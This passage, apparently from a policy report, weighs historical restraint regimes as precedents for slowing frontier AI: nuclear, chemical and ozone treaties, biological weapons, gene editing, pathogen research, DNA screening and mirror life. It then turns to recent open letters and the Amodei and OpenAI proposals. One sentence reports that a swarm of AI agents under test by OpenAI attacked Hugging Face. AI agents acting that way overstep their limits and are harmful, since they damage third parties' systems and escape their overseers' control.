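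Both sides could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. FAS estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) gives SIPRI's count of deployed warheads in January 2026 as 1,796 for Russia and 1,770 for the United States. These totals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. They also predate the treaty's expiry, so they cannot show whether either side has begun to expand.

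### Gas, from Ypres to Syria

Governments had tried to ban chemical weapons long before they succeeded. A declaration agreed at The Hague in 1899 prohibited projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders rather than projectiles, and all the major armies on the Western Front soon used gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries keep stocks. Iraq violated it repeatedly in the 1980s by using chemical weapons against Iran and then against its own Kurdish citizens, and faced almost no penalty at the time.

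The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use. Its 193 members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also make routine visits to chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did during the treaty's first quarter-century. Members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members.

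Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of this stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, which Russia had also missed. Other members accepted the delay because inspectors could see that destruction was continuing.

Later attacks showed that destroying declared stockpiles did not eliminate chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack outside Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the convention within weeks and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held Syrian forces responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018. The United States launched missile strikes after both attacks, and the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights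 in 2021. Inspectors could not visit suspected undeclared sites until the Syrian government fell in December 2024. In September 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design, to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats. Russia denies responsibility.

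An army gains little from using gas against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and the wind may carry it back. Gas remains useful against civilians sheltering in cellars, or for attacking one person at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been most successful at eliminating the large stockpiles that armies had least use for. Small quantities kept for covert use are much harder to find, and small quantities are the main danger with any technology that a single actor can misuse.

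### Why the ozone treaty did so well

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a ban, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing ones.

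The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had little reason to free-ride. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would cost the country $21 billion. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports that the agency put the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if the world acted together and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Even if the second figure was ten times too high, acting alone would have returned more than six times its cost. In Olson's terms, the world was a privileged group, with one member willing to supply the good for everyone.

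Other countries needed more persuasion. Members banned trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them. In Barrett's model, this kind of threat turns joining into an assurance game. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without regulation, in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Their result is closer to an upper limit on the treaty's effect than a best estimate, because a country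 that stood to gain so much from acting alone would have been unlikely to let the damage continue for eighty years.

Scientists also detected a large violation of the treaty. Global production of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, should have ended by 2010. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected, and that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

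Detecting the increase in CFC-11 emissions took more than five years, which was soon enough for the ozone layer. Part of the increase remains unexplained because few monitoring stations are close enough to other possible sources. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so scientists could measure a violation without anyone's permission, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

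### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could defect | What defecting paid | Could others see it? | Substitute | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | One state with the bomb and one building it | A monopoly, or an end to the rival's | Only with inspectors inside the country | None | Punishment without a veto, never adopted | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 40 capable states | A deterrent against stronger enemies | Declared sites, yes; secret ones, often late | An ally's protection | From bombing to almost nothing | Nine nuclear states |
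| US–Russian limits | Two states | Little, once both could retaliate | Launchers, yes; warheads, less well | The weapons they kept | A build-up by the other side | Large cuts, but no binding limits since February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any industrial state, and some small groups | Little in battle, more against civilians | Large stocks, mostly; small ones, rarely | Other weapons | Missile strikes, sanctions or none | Declared stocks gone, some use continues |
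| Montreal Protocol | A few producers at first, later many firms | A modest saving in cost | Yes, after a few years | Yes, within a few years | Loss of trade, domestic prosecution | Near-complete phase-out |

The number of actors explains little about whether restraint succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, while almost 200 governments phased out CFCs. Restraint went furthest where countries had little to gain by defecting and a substitute was available. Detecting violations was not enough on its own. North Korea built nuclear weapons even after inspectors caught it breaking the rules. But with five cases and five conditions, nobody can work out how much each condition contributed, especially since the ozone treaty had nearly all the favorable conditions at once.

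Frontier AI has few developers, just as the atomic bomb had few builders in 1946. The potential gains look large, much of the work is hidden, and a company that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent substitute. Restraint on advanced AI therefore looks more like the case in the first row of the table than the one in the last. Developers would give up much less by obeying a narrower rule, such as one requiring tests before release, so that rule would belong further down the table.

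### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

A sceptic could argue that throughout this history states gave up what they no longer valued and then signed a treaty about it. The timing often supports this. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the NPT. Congress ordered the destruction of old American chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. In 1991 both withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. FAS notes that the United States and Russia planned their newer nuclear forces on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits, so years of compliance may have required little sacrifice.

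The better test is whether anyone who still wanted the forbidden thing held back. The makers of cheap foam still wanted CFC-11, and their emissions fell after scientists and campaigners exposed them. China and India had growing refrigerator industries and joined the ozone treaty once it offered money. Taiwan restarted secret nuclear work in the 1980s and stopped when the United States found out. They all changed course under pressure or for payment, which a loss of interest would not explain. In Taiwan's case, though, the pressure came from its protector rather than from the NPT. The matching study of NPT membership described earlier also suggests that the treaty had some real effect, though any such comparison is open to doubt.

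Rules can also change what people value. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded. It resumed the search when the threat returned, and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. By 1990 substitutes were on the way, which helped the treaty succeed, but the prospect of a treaty had helped to bring them about. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a firm prospect of rules that makes safer designs worth paying for.

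The expiry of New START in February 2026 is a clearer test than most of whether a treaty can restrain arsenals. If the treaty was limiting the United States and Russia, their deployed warheads should increase faster than they did before it expired. If neither country wanted more warheads, little will change. Growing rivalry with China could increase the American number in either case.

### Luck, and the cases people remember

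None of the nuclear treaties prevented the closest calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

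Eighty years without a nuclear war is weak evidence of safety, as a clean record is for other rare disasters. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be about 45 per cent. A nuclear war would also have left fewer historians to study the record, which makes a record without one more likely to be observed.

The treaty also succeeded partly through luck, because the hazard developed slowly enough for scientists to find it in time. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. Had industry used bromine compounds in refrigerators, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole could have opened everywhere, and in all seasons, during the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

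People who write about governing AI tend to choose the same few precedents because they are famous successes. Few mention the 1899 declaration on gas, or the one from the same conference that banned dropping explosives from balloons and lapsed after five years. Coe and Vaynman's finding that rivals rarely agree on arms control helps correct this bias. There is also some bias in the other direction, because weapons that governments quietly decided not to build leave no treaty or crisis, and historians seldom write about them.

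## Case histories: biological weapons and the life sciences

Missile silos show up on satellite photographs, but even a visitor can mistake a biological weapons laboratory for a vaccine plant. The people who could cause harm also include individual scientists, most of whom work for universities and companies. The five questions about the nuclear, chemical and ozone cases apply to biology too, and the answers about visibility are the least encouraging.

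### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unreliable. The United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons, and it did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now almost 190 states, promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

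The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Vaccine and weapons plants use much of the same equipment, so whether a plant violates the treaty often depends on what its owner intends, and the Soviet Union would not have let foreign inspectors in anyway. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has tried this, and its 2022 resolution accusing the United States and Ukraine of violating the treaty won two of fifteen votes. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual disease outbreaks, but only about half do.

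The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did weapons research. Ken Alibek, later its first deputy director, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured American sites, saw no sign of a weapons programme and resigned soon afterwards. The visit changed Alibek's mind, but it might not have changed the minds of the leaders who began the expansion. They may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

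In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect, and some American scientists found the official story plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

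Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Under British and American pressure, Yeltsin banned the work in 1992 and agreed to an exchange of visits. The visits soon lapsed in a dispute over access, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. No government imposed sanctions for the two decades of cheating. Western governments instead paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

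The convention failed to prevent the largest biological weapons programme in history, but it gave Western governments a promise they could hold Yeltsin to. Most other members seem to have complied, though nobody can be sure without inspections, and many never wanted the weapons.

### Why the verification protocol failed

Iraq's case gave some reason to think that inspections could work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with unusually wide powers took four years to get Iraq's government to admit that it had made biological weapons. Some of their best evidence came from records of imports far beyond what the country's hospitals needed. But Iraq had just lost a war, and few undefeated states would accept such inspectors.

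BWC members began negotiating a milder system in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by the spring of 2001. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected violation. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

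The American objections conflict, because visits intrusive enough to catch more cheats would also reveal more secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in other arms control negotiations, and here no level of inspection satisfied Washington. Its concern about biodefence was real. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that the government called defensive but that some arms-control experts thought came close to violating the treaty.

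Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could be useful even if they never found a weapon. A government that cheated would have to make false declarations and keep a cover story ready for inspectors, which would cost more and involve more people who might talk. That seems right, but nobody knows whether it would have deterred one as determined as the Soviet Union. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke off without an agreement.

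In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though a panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attack would not have been prevented even if every government had fully complied with the Biological Weapons Convention.

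### Five days to finish

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to study it and six other topics. The group adopts its text by consensus, so any member can block adoption. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) describes how the group could not complete a final report in December 2025. The group made only modest progress in February 2026.

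The August session went better. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the secretariat's count, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, some of it informally. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's five remaining working days for 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

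Even if delegates agreed on the draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It would set up one mechanism for scientific advice, based partly on the chemical weapons treaty's advisory board, and another for international cooperation and assistance. Delegates have been negotiating what future discussions of verification might cover. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum would be better. He considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. The protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, but it would at least allow work on investigating alleged attacks.

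### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without waiting for governments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what they might create. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. By Berg's account, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They ended the general pause after seven months, agreeing to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments.

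Scientists had little to gain by violating the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who ignored it would get credit only by publishing, which would also expose the violation. The pause also didn't require anyone to give up the research permanently.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. It relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. The guidelines still bind institutions that do such research with NIH support. However, NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a broader policy that would also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease.

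Critics have objected more to who made the decisions and what they left out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic modification off the agenda, partly because they doubted the meeting could agree on more than safety. Leaving out weapons was a serious omission because Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building up Biopreparat. A wider agenda would hardly have made the Soviet delegates reveal a state secret, but it might have made their Western colleagues more suspicious.

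Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the public need not have been an obstacle. In 1976 the city council halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards, and the city wrote their advice into law. Berg thought Asilomar would be harder to repeat because most of the scientists involved in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak without considering an employer's commercial interests.

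### Edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The American national academies softened this position in 2017, saying trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, and a third child was born the next year. He had cited the academies' report to support his project. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was doing. Some told him they disapproved, but none stopped him or raised a public alarm. A journalist broke the story shortly before the planned announcement.

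Other scientists condemned the work almost unanimously. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, had said he wanted to do something similar. Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead. In a 2020 survey of 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

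The norm therefore failed to stop the first person determined to break it, but the response may have deterred others. Since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead, few patients have a strong reason to demand editing. But commercial interest is growing, and investors may respect the norm less than academics have. In 2025 American start-ups announced plans to research heritable editing, although Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it.

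### Twelve years of rules on risky pathogen research

Some virologists alter pathogens to learn how they might become more dangerous, and critics fear this research could cause the outbreak it is meant to prevent. In January 2012, after a dispute over bird flu experiments, leading flu researchers agreed to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After several American government laboratories mishandled dangerous agents, the government stopped funding certain experiments in October 2014. The Verge Today (2017) reports that NIH lifted this funding pause three years later and added a review by a multidisciplinary group. In 2023, Congress's auditors found that funding agencies had no clear standard for deciding which projects needed this review.

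A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived almost eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and would either make an agent more harmful, transmissible or resistant to treatment or have any of four other listed outcomes.

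The wording leaves a lot to judgment. Research with "a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome gets no money, while research that "could potentially result in" one may go ahead if a new independent body concludes it is not in the prohibited category. Researchers must first classify their own proposals, and the person most eager to do an experiment may also be the most optimistic about its safety.

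The review body can audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. A violation can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal funding. Suppose that avoiding review is worth one year's funding to a researcher, and that an audit always exposes a false statement. At the maximum audit rate, the expected loss from cheating is 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 years' funding, which exceeds the gain. If the body audits only 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to half a year's funding, and the researcher is better off cheating. How well the policy deters cheating will therefore depend on the body's staff and budget.

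Supporters of tighter control disagree about the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, praises the policy's case-by-case review because no list could anticipate everything researchers will try. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has also long argued for stricter rules, thinks the same flexibility could make the policy too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. Some evidence supports her, since about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain paused.

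The policy also has gaps that rewording would not close. It controls federal money, so a company or foundation that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and by the policy's own account, stopping everyone in the country would require a new law. Purely computational work, including the design of new agents, is mostly outside the ban. Other countries make their own rules. The funding agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. By then American researchers will have worked under at least four regimes in just over twelve years, which makes it hard for them to plan and for anyone to learn which rules work.

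### The provider that does not check

Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. Members of an industry consortium founded in 2009 have promised to do both. The consortium estimates that its members cover most of the market.

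Screening DNA orders costs the provider money, but the benefit goes to everyone. Suppose a provider earns $20 on an order before screening, which costs $5. A provider that screens keeps $15, while one that doesn't keeps $20, or can charge $4 less and still earn $1 more per order than its careful competitor. Customers receive the same DNA either way, so the careful firm gains no commercial advantage from screening. Even if careful firms have 80 per cent of the market, the public gets less than 80 per cent of the protection, because somebody with bad intentions needs only one supplier.

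A large buyer can reverse the incentive to skip screening. Suppose that federally funded laboratories place a share f of all orders and may buy only from providers that screen. A provider that screens can serve everyone and earns $15 per order. One that does not screen earns $20 per order but loses the federal business, so it averages $20(1 − f) across all orders. Screening is therefore more profitable once f is above a quarter. The rule would not affect providers that sell only to other customers, but it would make screening the more profitable choice for many firms without any inspections.

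The United States adopted this approach in April 2024, in a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from providers that screen orders, starting the following spring. Trump's executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left laboratories unsure whether the old requirement still applied. The July 2026 policy on risky research contains no rule on screening orders. The only evidence of a more permanent solution is a bipartisan Senate bill. *US Biosecurity Oversight Faces Its Biggest Overhaul in Decades* (2026), an AI-written article in The Machine Herald, described the bill in April as one of several efforts under way.

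The rules that clearly bind American suppliers in 2026 are therefore older and narrower. Regulations restrict who may possess especially dangerous agents and some of their genetic material, and export controls restrict some sales abroad, but neither imposes a general duty to screen. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making checks compulsory, but the European Parliament and member governments must approve the proposal first. Such a law could matter well beyond Europe if it also covered foreign firms that sell there. Several non-profit groups now offer free screening software, which reduces how much a firm saves by not screening.

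### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth relies almost entirely on one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet. According to Science Focus, scientists first warned in 1992 against trying, because immune systems might be unable to fight it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that researchers in China, the United States and Europe now broadly agree, including several who had once pursued the goal. A team writing for Think Global Health knows of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life.

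The consensus includes people who disagree about much else. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended gain-of-function research on pathogens, concluded in June 2026 that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. Wain-Hobson welcomed their conclusion in *More tedium to call out*, then argued that weighing risks against benefits in the same way would rule out the research they defend.

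Under its July 2026 policy, the United States will not fund the creation of mirror organisms. Huxiu reported that scientists were divided over a ban and that no government had yet passed a law against the research. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to decide where the limits should be, according to ECOticias. kz24.news reported that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September, and that *The Economist* urged governments to monitor orders for unusual components and restrict AI systems that could help with the work.

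The hardest remaining question is where to set the limit on mirror life research. Individual mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and scientists who work on them do not want to build an organism. But the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* points out that development runs along a continuum from single molecules to a whole cell. The World Health Organization reports that some scientists would stop at mirror ribosomes, which would make a mirror cell's proteins, and calls this a "red line" for them (WHO, 2026). An early limit leaves a margin for error but may prevent useful research. Banning only the finished organism would prevent almost none of it, but by the time the ban mattered, many laboratories might be able to take the last step.

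Restraint has been easy so far because scientists lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, which have few known uses. The World Health Organization also thinks the capacity to make them is at least a decade away, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*. The case shows that scientists can abandon a goal before reaching it when hardly anyone would profit from continuing. It is much weaker evidence that they would abandon one that promised large profits or a military advantage. The agreement will also need to last for decades, while the tools become cheaper and people who never signed it learn to use them.

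### How the violations came to light

| Case | Who could defect | What defecting paid | Could others see it? | Substitute | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most industrial states | An unreliable weapon, but a cheap one | Rarely | Nuclear or conventional weapons | Almost none | One vast secret programme, and few known others |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A few dozen laboratories | A few months' lead | Yes, on publication | Other experiments | Colleagues' disapproval | Held for seven months |
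| Heritable genome editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Fame, perhaps profit | Usually after a birth | Embryo testing | Prison in China | One known offender |
| Risky pathogen research | Many laboratories | Publications and grants | Partly, through grant reviews | Safer experiments, for some questions | Loss of federal funds | American rules still changing |
| DNA order screening | Every provider | Lower costs | Seldom | None | Some lost customers, at most | Mostly voluntary |
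| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Little | Early steps, yes | Single mirror molecules | Loss of American federal funds | No known attempt |

People exposed the worst violations in this table, with little help from satellites or sensors. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet programme, and a journalist revealed He's experiment. A large secret programme needs many employees, and any of them may talk, though the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of people quiet for more than fifteen years. A small project has fewer potential informants, and those who knew about He's work mostly kept it to themselves. They had no duty to report it and no obvious authority to report it to.

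Governments could change that fairly cheaply by requiring scientists to report such work to a named office and protecting those who do. The same measure could help with AI, where a hidden training run leaves few physical traces but needs skilled engineers. It would work less well in countries that imprison informants, and it could not help against someone working alone.

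## Surveys, open letters and what AI leaders say they want

Scientists gave up mirror bacteria with little resistance because hardly anyone wanted to make them, whereas many people want more capable AI. Whether the companies building it face a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or no dilemma depends on what each would do if its rivals held back. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, but executives, employees, researchers and voters have said what they want in open letters, essays and surveys.

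### A letter to stop and a letter to prepare

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which committed them to nothing specific. No leading developer paused, and Musk incorporated his own AI company in the same month the letter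 was published.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,224 signers who worked for frontier developers. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

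The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures made soon after publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign, but that is not evidence that they disagreed, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so we cannot infer what a typical employee wants from the number of signatures. Some of the people who direct the research did sign, which shows that they want the option of slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, while Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

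One reason for asking only for tools was to let people who disagree about timing sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that somebody needed a plan for one. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. The other reason was competition. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, concluded that survival depends on coordination because nobody will stop on their own.

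Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone, accused the signers of understating the danger. Others doubt that a lack of tools is the obstacle. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the view that the US government could already make American companies pace their work, with almost no preparation. That may well be true, since a government can order its own firms to stop without any new technology. The argument is less convincing for China, where the United States would need some way to check what developers were doing.

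### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's

Amodei's public position has moved quickly. In June 2026 he wanted the government to make safety tests mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. This fits Gan's finding that delay is only as useful as the safety research done during it. Amodei said the matter was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and because, in July, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform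 for sharing AI models.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help because antitrust law restricts such talks. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Race Could Spin Out Of Control* adds that Anthropic's evaluators could publish their findings without the company editing them, except to remove sensitive information.

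On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises them in most detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block training as well as release.
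- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without the required safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger.

Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on itself. That would allow 26 rounds a year. The rule would not limit how much a model could improve in each round.

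Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

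| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A government agency, under a law | Developers, through shared standards |
| Measure of capability | Left to the agency | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
| Who checks | Government, licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| What happens to a violator | The agency blocks the model | Not stated |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures. But its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will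 matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The two proposals suit different games. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In an assurance game, shared standards and published measurements could solve that problem without penalties. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If he is right, confidence in most competitors is not enough, and somebody needs the power to stop a company that abandons its commitments.

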